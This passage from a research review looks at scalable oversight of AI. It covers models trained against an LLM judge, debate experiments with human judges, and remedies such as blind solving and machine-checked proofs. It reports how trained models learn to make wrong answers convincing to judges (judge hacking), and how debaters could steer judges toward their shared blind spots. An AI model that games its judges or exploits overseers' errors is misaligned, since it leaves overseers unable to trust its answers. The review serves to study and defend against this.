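### Lay readers, short conversations and no opponent

That correction is the nearest any of these experiments came to giving the persuader an opponent, but the contest wasn't fair, because the researchers told people that the first AI had misled them and then gave the second AI the last word. A real opponent would have to win the argument without anyone vouching for it. In the other conversations, nobody was there to point out facts the persuader had left out.

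The participants were also ordinary members of the public, mostly with no special knowledge of the subject. Experts might notice an omission immediately, much as they were unimpressed by irrelevant neuroscience. The experiments can't test Stafford's prediction that people would stop trusting a model that kept lying to them, because participants only read brief explanations or had a conversation or two. Some of the effects do last, and between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later. Outside an experiment, though, many people may not spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

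Another limitation of the political study is that most of its issues were policy questions with no agreed right answer, so they can't be used to measure how often a judge accepts a wrong answer. The study shows that the most persuasive models made more false claims, but a person who changed their mind about a tax may have ended up with a better or worse opinion.

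## A model trained to satisfy a judge that sees only its answer

School mathematics, unlike political policy, has agreed right answers, so researchers can easily count how often a judge accepts a wrong one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on arithmetic word problems using a judge that had no answer key, then compared the judge's verdicts with the key.

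The model judged its own answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each practice question, with a short trace of its working, then reread each answer and scored it for correctness. Zhou counted a score of 0.5 or more as acceptance and trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Developers use schemes like this when they have no human labels, assuming that a model's judgment of an answer is a usable stand-in for its correctness.

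### More acceptance, no more right answers

Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent on 1,319 new questions, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 21 percent before training and 20 percent after.

Splitting the answers into right and wrong ones shows where the extra acceptance came from:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

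In one run that Zhou breaks down, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted (the false-positive rate) rose from 65 to 91 percent during training, while the share of right answers it accepted (the true-positive rate) stayed at about 96 percent. Out of every 100 answers, the judge at first accepted about 20 of the 21 right ones and 51 of the 79 wrong ones. After training, it accepted nearly all of the 20 right ones and 72 of the 80 wrong ones.

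Even before training, the judge's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. The judge accepted 96.4 percent of right answers and 65.1 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.48. An accepted answer was therefore right 28 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for an answer picked at random. After training, the judge accepted 96.5 percent of right answers and 90.6 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.07. An accepted answer was then right about 21 percent of the time, hardly better than picking at random.

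The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because acceptance can't exceed 100 percent. Only accepted wrong answers can push acceptance above accuracy, so a model that is right 21 percent of the time can have a gap of at most 79 points. Zhou's model ended with a gap of 73.5 points, which shows how close to the limit training can get. The bound would hold for any judge, so the experiment couldn't have falsified it, though Zhou calls it falsifiable.

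The bound also means that a small gap doesn't prove the judge is reliable. The model's accuracy was only 20 percent because Zhou deliberately kept it from reasoning before it answered. When Zhou allowed reasoning, on a related set of problems, the model got 84 percent right before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of them.

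Zhou repeated the main training with one change, rewarding answers that matched the answer key instead of answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy then rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance didn't inflate, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's acceptance, not from the training algorithm.

Selection can produce the same result without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and chose among them by the judge's verdict. This is how the persuader in the earlier calculation chose, here with 16 candidates. Choosing this way instead of taking a single program widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27 to 29 percent.

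The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than those it had accepted before, but they contained arithmetic errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times the model's size accepted the answer. Almost everything in it is coherent, and a reader who checks whether each sentence follows from the last could easily skip the final addition.

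### Asking other judges

One obvious remedy is to use a judge that the model never trained against. Zhou gave the same answers to several judges, and the table shows the share of wrong answers each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
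| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Every judge that saw the answers accepted more of the wrong ones after training, including judges from other companies. Requiring three judges to agree did little better than using Llama alone. This was the panel's best run, and its average over three runs was 65 percent. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, only 47 percent of the wrong answers would have passed all three (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

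The panel has the same weakness as the witnesses to the theft who only repeated one another, because its judges all read the same text and asked how right it seemed. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does the panel under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never makes acceptance less likely. Unlike an opponent in a debate, no judge on the panel has a reason to look for the mistake. When Zhou made the panel's unanimous verdict the reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

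Judges from different companies also reject some of the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. A majority vote of five judges was little better. One model lost 85 percent of its correct answers about these capitals, and another lost 95 percent.

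### Better judges

In Zhou's table the larger Qwen judges do somewhat better than the small one. Wang studied the effect of judge size more directly, by training two small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of problem against judges of different sizes. Both trained models could write out their working. The table shows results for the smaller one, which has half a billion parameters and got 33 percent of its answers right before training.

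| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Late in training | Model's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 percent of wrong answers. It was a better predictor how reliably the judge scored right answers above wrong ones before training began. Judges that did this more reliably tended to be misled less by training (correlation −0.69), but with only 12 pairings of model and judge, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

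So a better judge helps, but even the Qwen 7B judge ended up accepting 47 percent of wrong answers, three times the rate at the start. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80 percent of right answers, which gave this judge a likelihood ratio of 5. Late in training, the ratio was at most 1 / 0.47 = 2.1, even if the judge accepted every right answer.

Training against weak judges made the model much worse at arithmetic. With the OLMo 1B judge, acceptance reached 100 percent as accuracy fell to 2 percent, a gap of 98 points. Zhou had assumed that the model's accuracy before training set the practical ceiling for the gap, which here would have been 67 points, but this holds only if training does not change accuracy.

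Wang also rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the accuracy of the larger of the two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by 5.4 points, while no judge's reward had produced a detectable gain. The smaller model didn't detectably improve under either kind of reward, so the judges didn't cause its failure to learn.

How much of a blind spot two judges share depends on which two they are. Zhou and Wang seem to disagree about whether errors carry over from one judge to another, but their results for Llama are roughly consistent. Zhou describes a blind spot that all the judges share, whereas Wang found that wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it only in part. Wang measures how far a judge's false-positive rate has moved from its starting point towards 100 percent. For the larger Qwen judges' errors,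 Llama's rate moved between 7 and 36 percent of the way. On the same scale, Zhou's Llama judge moved 17 percent and the Gemma judge 65 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

In the last row of Zhou's table, the original 4-billion-parameter judge solved each problem itself, without seeing the model's answer, and accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. It accepted 97 percent of right answers and about 1 percent of wrong ones. As a result, about 96 percent of the trained model's accepted answers were right, instead of 21 percent.

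Hiding the answer from the judge turned out to be unnecessary. In a test on 128 questions, Zhou let the judge see the answer but made it write down its own answer before comparing the two, and the false-positive rate was 1.2 percent. The rate had been 71.9 percent when Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject when uncertain.

A judge that works out its own answer first can accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. This judge solves about 93 percent of the problems, so its false-positive rate can't be much above 7 percent, and it is usually far lower because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number. Training can make the model's answer more convincing, but it doesn't change what the judge works out alone. A stronger judge or a panel that scores how right the answer looks lacks this protection, which is why independence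 helped more than either.

Zhou's comparison may overstate the effect of independence alone, because writing down an answer also makes the judge work through the problem. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge that scored answers could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 and reason first. Some of the improvement probably came from this extra work. For a human judge, independence and extra work go together, since it is hard to commit to an honest answer without working it out.

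When Zhou used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the inflation never started. Having a reliable judge stopped the model from learning to convince it of wrong answers, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic didn't improve in this experiment.

A medical study found the same difference between asking a model for independence and enforcing it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 patient cases together with a clinician's diagnoses, and told it to analyze each case before considering them. In 48 percent of a small sample, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent of cases when it hadn't seen them.

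### People who answer first

These models are small, and Zhou's were kept from reasoning, so the 91 percent is not a forecast for people. However, human evaluators did accept more wrong answers after approval training, and experts can fail to use what they know once they have seen a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent.

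*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the closest human test of answering before seeing the AI's answer. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations agreed with a panel of experts, and the other half contained an error but sounded equally professional. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

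Trainees copied the misleading advice completely 47 percent of the time when they saw it first, and 26 percent of the time when they answered before seeing it. With good advice, the two groups did about equally well, choosing the experts' plan and reason 66 and 65 percent of the time. A trainee's full agreement with the advice therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.4 if the advice came first and 2.5 if the trainee answered first. That is a real improvement, though much smaller than Zhou's.

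Wrong AI advice also reduced people's accuracy in other experiments. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in mock criminal cases. Wrong AI support hurt their accuracy most when they received it before giving their own judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its advice and explanation immediately. The figure was 27 percent with a step meant to make them think first, such as answering before seeing the advice or waiting 30 seconds for it. People with no AI were right 49 percent of the time, so people who saw the wrong advice did worse even with the added step.

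Answering first can also make people ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who diagnosed first changed only 5 percent of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

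Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way around this stubbornness. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. On 10 earlier datasets, this was 4.5 points more accurate on average than showing people the advice. But it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because both people then had to be right to outvote it. The method improved overall accuracy because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, which a judge can't assume about a persuader. A judge would be safer using their own answer to check the AI than giving the AI a vote.

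All of this requires a judge who can solve the problem. In Zhou's programming experiment, making the judge commit first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a model with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. People may often be in the smaller model's position. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments on nearly 4,000 questions related to overseeing AI. On the questions one model got wrong, groups of three people were right 37 percent of the time without help and 21 percent of the time after seeing three candidate answers from an AI. The comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that seeing the candidates made people less accurate, and that people working alone would miss most of the model's errors.

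This method also works unusually well for arithmetic because there are so many possible wrong answers. On a question with two options, everyone who is wrong picks the same wrong answer. A person who gets such questions right 60 percent of the time, and accepts a model's answer only if it matches their own, will accept 40 percent of the wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. With explanations, the judge would instead reject correct answers, since two correct explanations rarely match word for word. A judge could write down beforehand what a good explanation would have to account for, but Zhou leaves answers of this kind to future work.

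### Proofs that a computer can check

A judge who can't solve a problem can sometimes use a mechanical check instead. Suppose a model offers a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have never settled. No judge has an answer of their own to compare it with, but if the model writes the proof in Lean, the judge can use Lean to check it.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every definition has to be exact, and every step has to follow from earlier ones by a small set of fixed rules. A short program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It would reject a proof that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, for example. Whether a proof is elegant, simple or confidently written has no effect on whether it passes.

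A machine-checked proof is an extreme case of a sign that is hard to fake. Unless the checker has a bug, it will never accept a proof of a false statement, however many attempts a model makes.

This protection covers few explanations. Nobody can prove in Lean that a housemate left the crumbs on the kitchen table, because that depends on facts about the world, not on what follows from definitions. Even for the conjecture, the kernel checks only the proof, so a model's plain-English explanation of why the proof works could still be appealing and wrong.

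People also have to check that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture. If one definition is subtly off, the kernel can correctly accept a proof of something else. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and experts can write their own version before they look at the model's.

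## Human judges of debates between AI systems

Debate relies on the possibility that another AI can find and point out a mistake in an answer that the judge can't work out and no program can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who hears both sides should reach the truth more often than one who hears a single persuader.

### What the premise requires of a judge

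Suppose a burglar ate in the kitchen and stole the laptop, but an AI tells the tenant that a housemate had a snack. The story is simple and coherent, and it explains all the evidence mentioned so far. An opponent can show that its scope is too narrow by mentioning the missing laptop. If the story looked simple only because one name hid ten assumptions, an opponent could list them. Internal coherence is harder to attack, because a careful lie doesn't contradict itself. The opponent has to dispute a premise instead, and the judge then has to decide which debater is right about the facts.

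The judge therefore has to let a good objection outweigh an appealing story. The judge also has to resist bad objections to true answers, because the dishonest debater gets to object too. Suppose objections lead the judge to reject 70 percent of false answers and 30 percent of true ones. Surviving the objections then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3, even if true and false answers look equally simple and coherent. In general, if objections defeat a share a of false answers and a share b of true ones, the ratio is

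(1 − b) / (1 − a).

The premise of debate is that a is larger than b. If debaters learned to defeat 60 percent of true answers, the ratio of a to b would fall to 1.3.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. This standard is demanding because a design can do well on typical arguments and still fail if a false answer beats every other. Training debaters to win would push them towards that answer.

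The premise is also about lying, and a debater can be wrong without lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as effectively as an honest opponent defends the truth. They had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions before a model judge. The models won more often when arguing for the side they already favoured. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the side the debaters didn't favour higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the study couldn't test accuracy, but its results count against treating clarity as a sign of sincerity.

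### Debates about a hidden story

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes early trials in which one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The later experiments with human judges have fallen short of that target, one of them narrowly.

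Several studies of debate used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, tried to choose between the answers. The arguments didn't improve their accuracy, but short extracts a person had picked from the passage did. A follow-up by the same group added a round of counterarguments and still found no benefit.

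*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had better results with longer exchanges. Its debaters were mostly people, and its judges saw none of the passage except short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. About half of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do more often. In debate, 46 percent of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer with skill.

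In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models that could read a science-fiction story the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question and the answers. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answer was right, judges became more accurate.

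That result is surprising after the experiments on single persuaders. In the strongest version, each debater generated 16 candidate arguments and presented the one that a model rated most persuasive. In the earlier calculation, simplicity gave the judge almost no information once both sides had that many candidates. If judges had relied on signs like simplicity, their accuracy should have moved towards 50 percent as debaters chose among more candidates. Something else in the arguments must have favoured the truth, most likely the quotations.

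Software checked every quotation against the story and showed the judge which ones were genuine, so a debater couldn't pass off invented quotations as real, which Wen and colleagues' reading model had done. The check doesn't catch misleading omissions, but an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing lines and has an incentive to do so. Persuasiveness helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one in this setting, because the story usually contains more lines that support the right answer.

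This also limits how far the gains carry over to other questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that experiments on debate often study judges who lack the decisive evidence, and that debate can win in those cases by revealing it. When no text is hidden from the judge, the debaters may have nothing comparable to reveal. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used models as judges and found mixed results on tasks without hidden text.

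One-turn debates without a hidden text did little to improve people's accuracy in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). The 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and could consult GPT-3.5. They were right 69 percent of the time with the chatbot alone and 73 percent when they also saw an argument for each answer. The chatbot alone was right 75 percent of the time, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers. Copying doesn't work in a debate experiment where a persuader argues for the wrong answer half the time, but outside the laboratory a new method of oversight has to give more accurate results than copying does.

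### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people already have opinions, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. On the COVID-19 claims, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptical judges, so debate was less helpful to the judges whose prior beliefs were more likely to mislead them.

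Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics on which people's beliefs were probably weaker. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

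A participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and then between two specific ones. In this example, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. The participant then read a debate and answered again, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 both times. Participants were told not to look anything up.

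Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and they wrote at the same time because the group had previously found that judges favour whoever speaks second. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong | Average confidence |
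|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 57 → 73 |

The consultant changed about two in five people's minds whichever side it argued, so a change of mind after a consultancy was no evidence that someone had moved toward the right answer. People also became much more confident. After a debate, 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer moved to the right one.

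### How much of the gain came from the starting point

The debate group started at 41 percent accuracy, 10 points below the consultancy group and below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of its gain could be chance, since people who guess again will tend to move back toward 50 percent without learning anything. But guessing doesn't explain why those who read debates abandoned 35 percent of their wrong answers and only 11 percent of their right ones. People who were just guessing again should abandon both at the same rate.

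The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Final accuracy differed by 9 points, but the groups were small, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −6 to 24 points. The groups also differed in their initial beliefs. In the consultancy group, 48 people started with the right general belief and 32 with the wrong one, while the debate group was almost evenly split. It is fairer to compare debate and consultancy separately for people who started with the right belief and people who started with the wrong one.

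| General belief at the start | Debate, right before → after | Consultancy, right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Wrong | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |

Among people with the right general belief, the two groups started almost level and the debate group finished 12 points ahead. This agrees with the overall result, though each cell in this table has fewer than 50 people. People with the wrong general belief gained the most from debate, the reverse of what Rahman and colleagues found. But these people also had the most room to improve, and a vague impression about supersonic aircraft is probably easier to give up than a conviction about vaccines. After the debate, they were still wrong more often than right.

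In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Someone who had read about the supersonic ban, for example, might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 51 percent on the debated statement and 58 percent on the related one. If the gain is real, people had learned something about the broader subject and hadn't just picked the better debater. The gain could also be due to chance, since the interval for the second figure runs from 49 to 67 percent.

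### What the debates didn't test

The questions were simple: most depended on a single fact that the participant didn't know, and none required a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them, and some labels are debatable. A careful reader could well reject the supposedly true statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". The study used that statement only to sort participants by belief, but mislabeling it would put some well-informed people in the wrong group.

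The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win and could not choose their positions. The debater on the false side had to defend whichever false statement Carro and colleagues had written, whereas a debater free to choose could look for a falsehood that people find especially easy to believe. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have argued less forcefully for falsehoods. Carro and colleagues worried that, because it was trained to be truthful, it would drift towards agreeing with its opponent, so they told both sides to keep to one coherent line of argument. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, as the 2025 experiments suggest, the true side had an advantage that training could remove. Kenton and colleagues are among those who train debaters to win, but they use a model as the judge.

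Two copies of one model also share its mistakes. If Claude had been wrong about Concorde, neither copy could have corrected the other. Carro and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could make sure that one debater in each debate defended the right one. A developer using debate on an open question can't be sure that either debater will.

### Confidence and majority votes

People who were confident after reading a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled participants from several of the debate experiments and found that 61 percent were right overall, compared with 74 percent of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 and 75 percent of those who gave at least 85. Only 28 percent of judgments reached 85. These figures imply that a confidence of 85 or more was about 1.9 times as common among people who were right as among people who were wrong. Confidence that high is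 therefore a useful sign, about as strong as simplicity was in the earlier calculation before anyone selected for it.

Judges' confidence may not be useful after procedures other than debate. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, raised average confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. Similarly, in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people who did online research became more confident in a chatbot's answers even when the answers were wrong. A developer who kept only the confident judgments would gain accuracy from debates, but with consultancy might just be selecting the cases in which the AI had persuaded the judge.

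Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the fact, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out what each group's majority vote would have been. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8 percent before and 65.3 percent after, the best final accuracy of any procedure they tried with people.

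The advantage of weighting comes to two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence. The advantage of voting is about what we would expect from combining independent judgments. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right 59 percent of the time after a debate, and a majority of three such people judging independently should be right 63 percent of the time.

Majority voting can also make a group less accurate than its individual members, if they are right less than half the time. When each judge is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of seven only 29 percent. In groups where most members had the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right 19 percent of the time before the debate and 44 percent after it, still below chance.

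In one experiment, small groups of judges discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Like consultancy, discussion made judges more confident without making them more accurate, perhaps because hearing other people give reasons feels like learning something.

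### Steering the judge towards a mistake

Having many people vote tends to cancel out random errors but not systematic ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several sources of systematic error in the judgments used to train AI, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that such errors can let a dishonest debater win, as Carro and colleagues report.

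In a recursive debate, one AI, usually called Alice, breaks a large claim into smaller ones, and an opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute. Alice then breaks that one down, and they repeat the process until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a procedure in which, whenever the original claim is false, Bob can efficiently find a flawed smaller claim to show the human judge. The judge still has to recognize the flaw, so Bob can identify the error and lose if Alice has arranged the argument so that its only false step is one that people reliably believe.

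So a judge who is right about almost everything may still be unsafe. Suppose people are wrong about 1 percent of small questions, and Alice can choose among 200 independent ways of arguing for a false claim, each resting on a different small question. The chance that people get at least one of those questions wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. The persuader is selecting as in the earlier calculation, but from the judge's errors instead of from simple-looking stories. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that do research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). When training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

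Bob can also exploit the judge by disputing a true step that sounds false. Proponents of debate share this worry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how developers might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, assumes good human input.

Geoffrey Irving suggests a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Bob could overrule the human judge's answers, but only on a small share of questions, ε. This would let an honest Bob correct the judge's systematic errors. Because a dishonest Bob could also overrule sound answers, Alice would win only if her argument held up whichever answers he overruled within that limit.

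The share is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 percent. A commenter on Irving's post raised the opposite problem, that all the questions bearing on a particular claim may make up far less than 1 percent of all questions. Bob could then overrule every answer that matters, and no honest argument would succeed.

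### The case for diverse juries

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of different kinds of judges could reduce the risk. In the example with 200 arguments, suppose three judges vote, each is wrong on about 1 percent of questions, and their errors are independent. Alice now needs a question that at least two of them get wrong, and only about 0.03 percent of questions qualify. Her chance of finding one among 200 falls from 87 percent to 6 percent. If the three judges have the same blind spots, her chance stays at 87 percent, and adding more judges like them doesn't lower it.

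Nobody has yet tested this with people. Carro and colleagues grouped voters only by which debate they had read. The nearest evidence comes from panels of language models that the researchers instructed to start with a right or wrong belief. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. When the panel mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent.

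Dissenting judges also changed their minds at different rates in the two kinds of panel. In three-judge panels made from one model, a judge in the minority abandoned a right belief 26 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 18 percent of the time. In mixed panels, those figures were 19 and 26 percent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, such as different religions and political views, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

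It isn't obvious how to pick a diverse human jury. When a debater can search for weak spots, the errors that matter are those that most jurors share. People who differ in age and politics may all neglect base rates and trust smooth explanations. Experts were less impressed than the public by irrelevant neuroscience, so mixing lay people with experts in the subject might reduce shared errors more than balancing a jury by background.

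### Restored virtues or added facts

A debate could help a judge in two ways. It could make simplicity, scope and coherence informative again, because an opponent exposes explanations that only appear to have them. Or it could supply facts, so that the judge needs to rely less on these virtues.

The experiments mostly suggest that facts help judges. Extracts from the passage helped Parrish and colleagues' readers when arguments didn't. The largest gains came where debaters could show judges genuine quotations from a text that the judges couldn't see. People also improved in Carro and colleagues' debates, even though the researchers had matched the true and false statements in length and detail and told both debaters to be coherent, which should have kept detail and coherence from distinguishing the two sides.

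One of the supersonic debates suggests how. The honest debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply is logical if no such aircraft existed. The honest case is less tidy, because it says the ban constrained "a functioning market" three years before Concorde entered service. A judge who compared only the logic might prefer the dishonest side. But many people have heard of Concorde, and anyone who remembers it can reject the false premise at once.

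Participants couldn't look the aircraft up, so the fact helped only those who recognized it or thought it was too specific to be invented. Specificity is a bad reason to believe a claim, as the political persuaders' invented statistics showed. Participants' inability to check facts may partly explain why accuracy reached only 58 percent in this experiment, compared with 88 percent with checked quotations, though the experiments also differed in their questions, debaters and length of exchange.

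Scope is the virtue that debate can most plausibly restore, because an opponent can add facts that a single persuader would leave out, such as the missing laptop. Once both sides have named the facts that help them, comparing how much each explanation covers becomes a fairer test. The competing advisers in the economic theory lacked this advantage, since they could offer rival stories but no new facts. Debate helps less with simplicity and internal coherence, because a capable debater can make either side's explanation simple and coherent.

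No experiment has yet separated these effects. A direct test would give judges the same facts in every debate and vary only how simply and coherently each side presents them. If judges still followed the better-presented side when it was wrong, that would show that having an opponent doesn't stop them from relying on presentation. Repeating the test with a single persuader would show whether an opponent at least reduces this reliance.

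## Debaters trained to win over a weaker judge

In most of those experiments, researchers only instructed the AI debaters to argue for a side. A developer who trained models by debate would reward them many thousands of times for winning, so they would learn whichever arguments work on the judge. Having an opponent might make true answers the easiest to defend, or both debaters might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The main experiments on this question use a language model as the judge, not a person.

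### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both as a generator, which solves competition mathematics problems, and as a critic, which argues that the solutions are wrong. The model can reason privately in both roles, and the judge reads only the finished text. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves about two thirds of the problems by itself. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Training never changes the judge, so it can't learn to spot the tricks that work on it.

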